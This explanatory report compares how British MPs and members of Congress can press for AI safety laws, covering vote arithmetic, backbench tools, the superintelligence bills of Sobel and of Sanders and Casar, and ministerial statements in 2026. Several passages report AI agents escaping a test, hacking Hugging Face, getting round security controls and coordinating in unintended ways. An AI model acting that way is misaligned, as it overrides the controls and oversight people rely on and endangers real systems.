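| | What the measure counts | Score | Members on the party's majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour MPs, 2024–26 | All Commons votes, leaving out absent MPs | 97.3 out of 100 | About 98.7% |
| Parties in Congress, recent years | Only votes that set most Democrats against most Republicans | Mostly around 90% or higher | The same |
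| Two largest groups of MEPs, 2014–19 | Votes with a record of each MEP's choice, counting abstentions | A little over 0.9 out of 1 | About 95%, if nobody abstained |

The last column exaggerates the gap between Congress and the others, because CQ Roll Call leaves out the votes on which the two parties agree. Labour's figure misses some disagreement because MPs can defy the whip by staying away, and the records don't show why someone was absent.

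The size of a party's majority matters as much as its discipline. Republicans won 220 of the 435 House seats in 2024, so if every member voted, three Republicans who switched sides could defeat their party. Labour's majority is much larger, so defeating it would take many more rebels.

### How many Labour MPs it would take

On 24 August 2026, 403 Labour MPs and 236 others could vote, giving the government a majority of 167, according to the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?* The remaining 11 MPs were the Speaker and three deputies, who don't normally vote, and seven Sinn Féin MPs, who don't take their seats. The majority was still 167 in early November.

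Suppose all 236 opposition MPs support an AI amendment that the government opposes. If 83 Labour MPs join them, the government still wins by 320 votes to 319. If 84 join them, the amendment passes by the same margin. The Institute for Government gives the number needed as 83, which is one too few. An abstention helps half as much as a vote for the amendment, because the government loses a vote but its opponents don't gain one. Defeating the government through abstentions alone would take 168 Labour MPs.

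These numbers hold only if every opposition party turns up and votes for the amendment. If the 116 Conservatives abstained, the amendment would need 142 Labour rebels to pass.

ControlAI's public list in May 2026 named 25 Labour MPs. If all 25 voted against the government and all the other parties joined them, the government would still win by 378 votes to 261. The campaign would need another 59 Labour MPs to defeat it. If 49 Labour MPs rebelled, as in the session's largest revolt, the government would still win by 69 votes.

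Not all 25 would rebel either, since a loyal Labour MP can sign ControlAI's statement without defying anyone. The 70 or so signatories of the letter backing Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill are a better guide to who might rebel, but they include peers and members of other parties.

### The welfare bill of July 2025

Labour MPs forced their own government to retreat in the summer of 2025. Ministers wanted to save £5 billion a year, partly by making it harder to qualify for personal independence payments, a disability benefit. More than 120 MPs signed an amendment that would have stopped the bill at its second reading, when MPs first vote on a bill's principle. According to *How Keir Starmer’s 2025 welfare rebels responded to the Milburn review* (Self, 2026), they made up over a quarter of the parliamentary Labour Party, and their leaders included two committee chairs and a former cabinet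 minister. They could have defeated the government if the opposition parties had joined them.

Starmer at first dismissed the revolt as "noises off". After days of negotiation, ministers weakened the plans. Then, 90 minutes before the vote on 1 July, they postponed the new restrictions on personal independence payments until after a review.

The rebels had got ministers to drop a central part of the bill, a concession that the recorded votes barely reflect and that a count of government defeats would miss entirely. An attempt to block the weakened bill failed by 328 votes to 149. Forty-two Labour MPs supported the attempt according to *How every MP voted on Labour’s welfare bill* (2025), though Cowley counts 44. The Conservatives abstained. Forty-nine Labour MPs then voted against the bill itself, but it passed that vote. It cleared the Commons later that month by 336 votes to 242, with 47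 Labour MPs against, according to Barber's *Here’s how MPs voted on the Universal Credit Bill* (2025).

Rebelling didn't end many careers either. The four MPs whom Labour suspended were back in the party by November 2025. After Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, two of the amendment's signatories joined the cabinet, according to Self, and several others became junior ministers, including Vicky Foxcroft, who had resigned as a whip over the bill. But some of the rebels had helped Burnham become prime minister, so a rebel whose leader survives may do much worse.

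The threat of a rebellion is less useful to people who want an AI law. The welfare rebels threatened to block a bill that ministers wanted, but AI safety campaigners mostly want ministers to introduce a new one, and until they do, MPs have nothing to vote against. MPs would have more leverage if ministers needed their votes for a related measure, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, or proposed an AI bill that campaigners thought too weak.

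### What happened to 4,361 amendments

Concessions like these are hard to find in voting records. Russell, Gover and Wollter looked for them in *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (2016) by tracing all 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012 and interviewing more than 120 people.

Backbenchers and the opposition look powerless in the raw totals. Ministers proposed 886 amendments, and Parliament accepted 95% of them. Other members proposed 3,475. Parliament accepted 125 of those but later reversed 99, so 26 survived, less than 1% of those proposed.

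But MPs and peers usually withdraw an amendment if a minister promises to reconsider, and the minister may later propose a government version. The researchers therefore grouped amendments with similar effects into 2,050 "strands" and followed each through both Houses. They found that 69% of government amendments had little policy substance. Of the rest, 60% followed pressure from parliamentarians who were not ministers. These figures suggest that nearly one government amendment in five was a concession of some kind.

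A companion paper by Russell, Gover and colleagues, *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, compares the success of proposals from government backbenchers and opposition parties. Under the Labour government, 12.5% of the strands that Labour backbenchers started led to some change, compared with 9.6% for the opposition parties, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the coalition government that followed, the figures were 33% for government backbenchers and 18.5% for the Labour opposition, a difference too large to put down to chance.

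Cross-party support made a larger difference under Labour. From 2005 to 2010, 20% of strands with such support led to a change, compared with 7% of the others. This is a good reason for AI campaigners to look for a Labour MP and a Conservative to propose an amendment together. But the proposals that attracted cross-party support may have been sensible ones that would have done well anyway.

Twelve bills are a small sample, and five of them date from a coalition government, when ministers had to satisfy two parties. A change that follows pressure in Parliament may also have other causes. Pressure groups lobby ministers and MPs at the same time, and Russell and Gover (2017), in *Legislation at Westminster*, think it impossible to separate the groups' influence from Parliament's. The study is good evidence that the 26 surviving amendments greatly understate what MPs and peers achieve, but it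 doesn't measure their influence precisely.

### Why ministers listen to their own side

Ministers expect the opposition to attack their bills, so they learn little from a hostile speech, and it rarely loses them a vote they were counting on. An objection from their own side is a warning that they may lose votes. One former minister told Russell and colleagues that "you'd be barmy" to ignore government backbenchers, but that you could "just plough on" when the opposition objected.

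Much of the negotiation between ministers and backbenchers happens before MPs see a bill. Departments have to write a plan for getting each bill through Parliament, including likely objections and possible concessions. Whips also pass backbenchers' complaints to ministers. If ministers change a bill at this stage, MPs may have nothing left to rebel against, so a vote without a rebellion can be a sign that backbenchers have already got the changes they wanted.

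Backbenchers can also sometimes push a reluctant government into legislating. In the 2000s, Labour MPs and trade unions pressed for a law making companies criminally liable for deaths caused by gross management failures. A source close to Tony Blair told Russell and Gover that Blair didn't want one. Backbenchers kept raising the issue through early day motions and bills of their own, and after years of pressure the government passed a law, partly to placate them. This kind of law is quite close to what PauseAI UK wants for AI developers, though the unions had much more influence in the Labour Party than any AI campaign has.

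So if Ruth's MP belongs to the governing party, speaking privately to a minister may achieve more than giving a speech. It works best if several colleagues say the same thing, because one unhappy MP is no threat to a majority of 167. But Ruth can't check that the conversation happened, and an MP who has done nothing could also claim to have raised the matter privately. She could ask which minister the MP spoke to and what the minister answered, or ask to see a written reply.

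### How the US Senate removed a ban on state AI laws

In 2025 a few Republican senators, whose leaders couldn't keep them off the ballot, defeated a plan backed by many in their party to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws. The House had passed a ten-year version in May as a clause in President Trump's main tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

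Senate Republicans used reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is meant for taxes and spending. So Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband funding.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, was the Republican who mattered most. She first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and performers. A day later she withdrew her support, saying the exemptions were too weak. She then worked with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to remove the whole clause. Two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, also opposed the ban. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

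Opposition to the ban was weaker than the lopsided result suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if all 47 senators on the Democratic side wanted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the ban's supporters probably expected to lose and saw no point in voting for it. Four Republicans are about 8% of the president's party in the Senate, whereas the 84 rebels needed in the Commons would be 21% of Labour's voting MPs.

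Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban, so senators heard from powerful officials in their states as well as from campaign groups and voters. Nobody appears to have measured how much the voters' calls and letters added to this pressure.

### Later attempts to override state AI laws

Republican leaders in the House tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up in December after members of both parties objected. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws remained in force unless a court blocked them.

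Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bipartisan draft of June 2026 was an attempt at compromise. In return for the three-year override of state laws on AI development, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the 269-page draft would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. One safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

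More members of Congress were willing to regulate AI after the incidents of that summer. But in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) expected progress to be slow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members still had no consensus in mid-September and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Congress had passed no law overriding the states by early December.

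### What holds back a member of Congress

Blackburn could get a vote on her amendment because the Senate ends its work on a reconciliation bill with a session in which senators can propose almost as many amendments as they like. Members of Congress rarely get a vote so easily. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and the Rules Committee, which they control, usually decides which amendments members can propose.

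House members can bypass their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign. In November 2025, four Republicans joined the Democrats to force a vote on releasing government files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the House then passed the measure 427 to 1. Few petitions get enough signatures, because members of the majority who sign are openly defying their own leaders.

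The Senate's majority leader largely controls its agenda, but a single senator can slow down routine business by refusing consent, which gives senators a bargaining tool that British backbenchers don't have. Removing the ban on state laws took only a simple majority, whereas a new federal law on testing AI models would probably need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and a majority in the House.

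Democratic leaders will be able to bring an AI safety bill to a vote from January 2027. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming every member voted. Volunteers who want a law that Trump opposes therefore need to persuade Republican members most of all.

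## What a backbench MP can start without the government

A backbencher can question a minister, lead a debate or present a bill even if the government objects, though a government with a majority of 167 can stop any bill from becoming law. The table lists these tools roughly in order of effort.

| Tool | What it costs the MP | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | A few minutes, often a researcher's | A minister's written answer |
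| Early day motion | A few lines, then asking colleagues to sign | Nothing |
| Oral question | Luck in a draw, or in catching the Speaker's eye | A minister's spoken answer, sometimes to a follow-up the minister hasn't seen |
| Westminster Hall debate | An application and a speech | A minister's attendance and reply |
| Backbench debate in the main chamber | Convincing a committee of backbenchers that enough MPs want to speak | A minister's reply, and sometimes a vote that doesn't bind the government |
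| Amendment to a government bill | Careful drafting, and waiting for a relevant bill | A debate and perhaps a vote, if the Speaker selects it; a change in the law if it passes |
| Presentation bill | Giving notice, with no speech | Nothing |
| Ten-minute rule bill | One of about two slots a week, and a speech | Ten minutes of the Commons' time |
| Ballot bill | Luck in a draw for 20 places, then months of work | A full debate for the first seven or so |

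The easiest request for Ruth, the invented chemistry teacher, would be a written question. Her MP's researcher can draft it from her letter, and a Labour MP can submit it without annoying the whips.

### Questions to ministers

An MP can submit an almost unlimited number of written questions and name a day for the answer. Ministers have to reply, but they can refuse if finding the information would cost too much, or describe existing policy instead of answering the question. In its reply to Lord Goldsmith's question about superintelligence, published by UK Parliament, the government said that existing regulators control most AI systems "at the point of use", which means they supervise the bank or hospital that uses a system more than the company that built it.

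Oral questions produce similar answers. In a Commons exchange transcribed by Westminster Brief, an MP cited warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons and asked for enforceable international standards. The minister described the rules that apply at the point of use and then new powers over chatbots, which address a different problem.

Answers like these are still useful to campaigners because they put the government's position on record, so MPs can notice if it changes and have something specific to dispute. Anneliese Dodds, the Labour MP for Oxford East, had submitted written questions about AI companies' international commitments. In the December 2025 debate, she told the minister she didn't entirely agree with the government that the companies were keeping those commitments.

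Early day motions get no reply. One with hundreds of signatures, like the Big Ask's, can show ministers how much support a bill would have, but one with only 20 mostly draws attention to the 630 MPs who haven't signed.

### The debate PauseAI UK helped to prepare

Westminster Hall is a second debating chamber where MPs discuss subjects without voting on them. On 10 December 2025, MPs held a 90-minute debate there on AI safety. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened it with PauseAI UK's help. In the transcript reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he urges other MPs to read the group's briefing.

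Mohamed said developers could lose control of their systems, and complained that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies". He asked for an AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to AI. He didn't ask for a pause, which is PauseAI's main demand. Another independent, Shockat Adam, said the question was not whether to halt AI's progress but how to make it safe.

Twelve other backbenchers spoke, with about three minutes each. Most concentrated on harms that people already experience, such as faked sexual images, biased systems, chatbots that give children dangerous advice, and the use of novelists' work without payment. Only Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP for Ceredigion Preseli, spent most of his time on superintelligence. He wanted a worldwide ban until scientists agree that companies can develop it safely, and asked the government to bring the United States and China together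 at a summit. Ben Spencer replied for the Conservatives that it was naive to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI. His objection is serious for an agreement that relies on trust, but less so for one with inspections.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and repeated that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Dodds had asked when an AI bill would come and whether it would require tests before release, and Narayan replied that the government does not speculate about legislation. He answered Lake by listing Britain's work on AI at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, but did not promise a summit. MPs then agreed, without a vote, that the House had "considered AI safety".

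PauseAI UK's help therefore produced a public act, the third of the four steps from a meeting to a decision, but the minister conceded nothing on the group's subject. The debate's broad title probably made it easier to find speakers but harder to get a concession. Because the 90 minutes covered so many subjects, Narayan could spend most of his reply on the ones where he had something to announce. A debate on one narrow question, such as whether companies must let the institute test models before release, would have been harder for him to avoid answering.

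### Ben Lake's debate in the main chamber

Lake next took the subject to the main chamber of the Commons. Two news articles give different dates for what looks like the same debate. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) has Lake due to speak on the evening of 26 October. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) gives the date as 19 November and quotes Lake as proud to lead the first debate on the subject in the chamber. He could hardly have said that if he had led one there three weeks earlier, so the October debate was probably postponed, though he may not have counted a short end-of-day debate.

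Both articles were published before the debates they describe, so they cover only what Lake planned to say. He wanted the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", pass binding rules for the most powerful systems and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek international cooperation. He had stronger examples than in 2025 because AI agents had since breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and an engineer who had recently left Anthropic was warning that superintelligence could threaten human existence within the decade.

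Debating time is harder to get in the main chamber than in Westminster Hall. The Backbench Business Committee, which allocates a limited number of debating days, expects applicants to name MPs from several parties who will take part. So Lake must have had some support beyond the four Plaid Cymru MPs.

Eleven days after the November debate, Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI. Other people had at least as good a claim to credit for this as Lake did. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that many of the prime minister's principles were already in the report that Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier.

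### An emergency power to shut down AI

A backbencher's best way to change the law is usually to attach a clause to a bill the government is already passing. Alex Sobel and ten other MPs tried this in March 2026, proposing their emergency shutdown power as new clause 12 (NC12) of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The Commons didn't add the power to the bill. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, Sobel wrote *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* for PoliticsHome, in which he called the power a "kill-switch" and urged the House of Lords to take it up in the autumn. His appeal implies that ministers hadn't accepted it. The bill was still unfinished on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it.

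NC12 was proposed as an amendment to a government bill, which was a good choice because government bills nearly always become law, along with any amendments made to them. A bill about attacks on energy and water could plausibly include an emergency switch, but probably not a ban on superintelligence. NC12 had eleven supporters, far too few to worry the whips. Its best chance was always that a minister would find the idea useful and propose a government version. The incidents of that summer made this more likely than it had been in March.

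### Three kinds of Private Member's Bill

When no suitable government bill exists, an MP can introduce a Private Member's Bill, which is a bill brought in by a legislator who is not a minister. At the start of each parliamentary session, usually about once a year, MPs can enter a ballot, and the 20 winners get priority for debating their bills. Other MPs can ask for a ten-minute slot after questions on a Tuesday or Wednesday to argue for a bill, or present one without a speech. In both cases the MP needs only a title and a one-sentence description at first, and the text of some bills is never written.

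They then compete for time on usually just 13 Fridays in a session, when many MPs are in their constituencies. Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* calls second reading, the debate and vote on a bill's principle, the hardest stage for these bills because so few get a debate. Government bills have all passed second reading since 1986.

Opponents can block a backbench MP's bill without a majority. If MPs are still debating the bill when the sitting ends, it loses its place, and supporters can force a vote before then only if at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. Bills that nobody has reached can go through without debate, but a single MP can stop them by shouting "Object", without giving a reason. Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate* (2025) records that on 11 July 2025 MPs objected to a bill that would have required a report on hospice funding,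 delaying it until a Friday in September. A bill that spends public money also needs a motion that only a minister can propose.

Success therefore depends heavily on the type of bill:

- Ballot bills: as a rough guide to recent sessions, between a quarter and a half become law. Most of those make modest changes that ministers support.
- Ten-minute rule bills: usually one or two become law in a session, and often none.
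- Presentation bills: a few succeed, generally with the government's help, out of a hundred or more.

Listings from the last session fit this pattern. Parallel Parliament's *Ballot Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* showed that 13 of the 20 ballot bills had got no further than introduction by January 2026, about 15 months after MPs presented them. At most seven had moved on, including one to encourage research into rare cancers, which had reached the Lords. That spring, 136 presentation bills were still at the first stage.

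An AI campaign that wants a law should therefore start with the ballot. Many of the 20 winners have no bill ready when the draw becomes public, and charities, companies and ministers send them suggestions. For a short period, a request from volunteers who live in a winner's constituency is unusually well timed. But a winner who wants the bill to pass has good reason to choose one ministers already like.

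### Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill

Sobel used the ten-minute rule on 8 September 2026, the day after Narayan reported to Parliament on the summer's incidents. ControlAI had drafted the bill and published a text the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly tried to develop one could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

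Testing directly whether a system meets this definition would be unsafe, so much of the text deals with earlier warning signs. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in a system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The government could require large suppliers of computing power to keep records of their customers. The text would also ban automated AI research, in which AI systems largely set the aims or methods.

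The ban on automated research comes closest to prohibiting what companies already do. In late November the AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies are "now using AI to build their next models". ControlAI's text would still allow this if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. A committee of MPs would normally examine questions such as how thorough that person's review must be.

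A committee would also correct mistakes, including several wrong cross-references in the published text. For instance, the clause on fines for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection about how often a minister must review an assessment. These errors are easy to fix, but a bill reaches a committee only if it gets a second reading.

The letter of support from more than 70 MPs and peers came three days after Sobel introduced the bill. The signatories included John McDonnell from the Labour left, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement.

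The letter is better evidence of support than the bill, since Sobel could introduce the bill without anyone's agreement. But the signatories would have struggled even to get a vote on it. Even if all of them had been MPs and had attended on a Friday, there would have been fewer than the 100 needed to end the debate and force a vote.

The government had already said no on the day Sobel spoke. The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) shows that the Commons sat that day with at least four other members' bills ahead of Sobel's, starting with one on homes and planning, so his bill almost certainly got no debate. Most likely an MP shouted "Object" when the clerk read out its title, or Sobel had already moved it to a later date, as MPs often do.

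### The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar

Two weeks after Sobel, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill with the same central aim. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a large group of left-wing Democrats. A member of Congress can introduce a bill on any day the chamber is sitting by handing in the text, without winning a ballot or waiting for a slot. If a proposal has a sponsor in each chamber, it can start in both.

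ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes the bill's contents, and the table compares them with those of ControlAI's text.

| | Sobel's bill, in the text ControlAI published | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
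| Rules for other advanced AI | Precautions against four dangerous skills, and a ban on automated AI research | A pause until a new federal department sets safety rules, then federal approval before deployment |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |

The American definition is easier to understand but probably harder to apply. AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some mental tasks and still fails at others, so a court would need to know which tasks count. ControlAI's definition avoids that problem, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a system could do to an army.

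Several employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support may persuade people who assume that only those outside the industry worry about superintelligence, but they don't speak for their employers.

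In September, ABC News said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had no date for a vote, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar can then reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities, though the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto would still be obstacles.

### Whether a failed bill is worth more in Washington

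MPs often bring in Private Members' Bills to draw attention to a subject. Sobel wrote that his might not deliver an international agreement by itself but would "compel the government to reckon with" the danger. The government did have to state a position, and it refused. Because Sobel belonged to the governing party, this was a little more awkward for ministers than the same speech from a Green would have been, while Trump had much less reason to care what Sanders introduced.

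Introducing a bill is also a weaker signal in Congress, where members introduce so many, than in the Commons, where ten-minute slots are scarce. But a bill can advance more easily in Congress once introduced, because a committee chair can take up a neglected bill, hold hearings on it or put a few of its clauses into a larger one without waiting for the president. The attempts to ban state AI laws through a tax bill and then a defence bill followed this route. In the Commons, ministers control nearly all the large bills, so Sobel's clauses will probably become law only if ministers adopt them.

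A failed American bill can also influence the next presidential election. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives see a ban as a priority for potential Democratic candidates as well as for Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. A British backbencher can similarly try to get a promise into their party's manifesto, but the party may not keep it, as Labour has not kept its 2024 promise on AI rules.

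A bill that won't pass is probably worth more in Congress than in Parliament, because other members can reuse it without the executive's help. The advantage is smaller while Trump can veto the result, and it applies more to the pause or the approval rules than to a complete ban, which few Republicans are likely to support. Britain's speed could outweigh this advantage. If a bill like Sobel's persuaded the prime minister, the government could probably turn it into law within about a year.

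The two systems also differ in what a constituent can ask for once someone has introduced a bill. Members of Congress can cosponsor a bill while it waits in committee, and the list of cosponsors is public. An MP can name up to 11 supporters when presenting a bill, but other MPs can't join later. An American volunteer can ask her representative to cosponsor the Sanders and Casar bill whenever it is before the House, whereas Ruth can only ask her MP to back Sobel's bill in a letter, a speech or an early day motion.

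## What moved British ministers on AI policy between 2024 and 2026

A British campaign for an AI law succeeds only if ministers change their minds, because they control nearly every bill that passes. Between 2024 and 2026 ministers promised a law on the most powerful models, postponed it, and then began to warn publicly that people could lose control of AI. They still have not introduced a bill.

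### The promised law, 2024 to mid-2026

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto. As Rough points out, it made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, spoke that autumn of legislating in 2025. He then put the bill off, and newspapers reported that ministers didn't want to get ahead of the Trump administration.

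Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, rejected a pause in AI development. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* quotes her as saying that a pause would leave the technology "to be exploited by other nations". Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK replied that no serious campaigner wanted Britain to stop alone, and that Britain, as host of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, should lead talks on an international agreement. As late as 20 May 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, responded to a call for enforceable international standards by listing what the government was already doing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

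### The statements of September and October 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents escaped from their test. He let Narayan attend cabinet. On 4 September the Commons science committee sent Narayan a letter asking about the escape (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later he made a written statement to Parliament.

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described agents that had got round security controls, reached real systems and coordinated with each other in ways nobody intended. One incident happened at the AI Security Institute. He accepted that AI could become a significant risk to public safety if it advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. But he said that existing security advice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which is an argument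 for better security more than for a new law. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team that responds when AI agents cause harm.

The government refused to back Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill the next day. At Labour's conference later that month, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued but probably commits no crime. British copyright law also does little to restrict models trained in California.

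Narayan went further in his second statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, on 12 October (Narayan, 2026). He said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He announced plans for responding to serious incidents, and more use of AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilot programmes had already found and dealt with 1,352 such weaknesses. He also said ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against "loss of control risks", for instance through near-miss reporting. The sentence on the bill was probably the most useful to campaigners in either statement, because the bill was already in the House of Lords and almost certain to pass.

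In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had passed earlier laws to protect child workers, but the state couldn't enforce them. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but didn't specify where legislation was needed.

### The select committee's ten gaps

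The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the AI Security Institute and officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats.

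In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the British system:

- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no legal right for the state to examine models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too little control over models that companies train and use internally
- no required evidence of safety before release
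- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights
- weak rules on liability and compensation
- weak protection for whistleblowers

The AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill. The committee pointed out that a company can withhold a new model or keep an incident secret, and doesn't have to act if the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does. The MPs wanted targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They thought none of these would be enough alone, partly because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

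Ministers normally have two months to answer a committee's report, so their reply is due in January 2027. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention. Anyone can submit evidence, whether or not their own MP is interested.

### Burnham's four principles

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees. According to the transcript that Byrne published, he put forward four principles for an international agreement:

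1. Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Transparency: developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification: outside experts, perhaps working inside the companies, can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI for good: developers maximise the benefits and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

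He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on this basis. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had set aside another £500 million for cyber defence, testing advanced AI and protecting public services.

None of this creates a legal duty for AI developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that ministers wanted an international agreement before any dedicated British AI law.

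| Proposal | The government's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| International agreement on human control of AI | A main aim of the G20 presidency |
| A British law on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, but no bill and no date |
| Independent testing before release | Encouraged, but voluntary |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Ministers are considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
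| Emergency power to shut down AI systems | No known commitment |
| New liability rules for developers | No known commitment |
| A ban on superintelligence | Refused |

Six days after Burnham's evidence, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law to slow the most advanced AI because it might cause Britain to lose access to the newest models. He acknowledged that the public wanted clear action, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). The worry about access is plausible. Narayan said in October that he had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for the AI Security Institute, which suggests that it had been in doubt. But the committee drew the opposite conclusion, that if companies can withdraw access whenever they like, Parliament has a reason to require it by law.

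### Competing explanations for the change

Ministers said they made the September statement because of the summer's incidents, and it is hard to see why else they would have made it. The incidents coincided with the change of prime minister, so nobody can say how Keir Starmer would have reacted. But members of Congress also became more willing to regulate AI that summer, without a change of leader.

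The AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November probably had less effect than Burnham's evidence to MPs suggests. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained highly uncertain. Burnham quoted this warning to MPs the day after he received the letter. But he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he said he had taken considerable advice before speaking. The letter seems to have supported an announcement he already meant to make. The institute's earlier advice may have mattered much more, but most of it is private.

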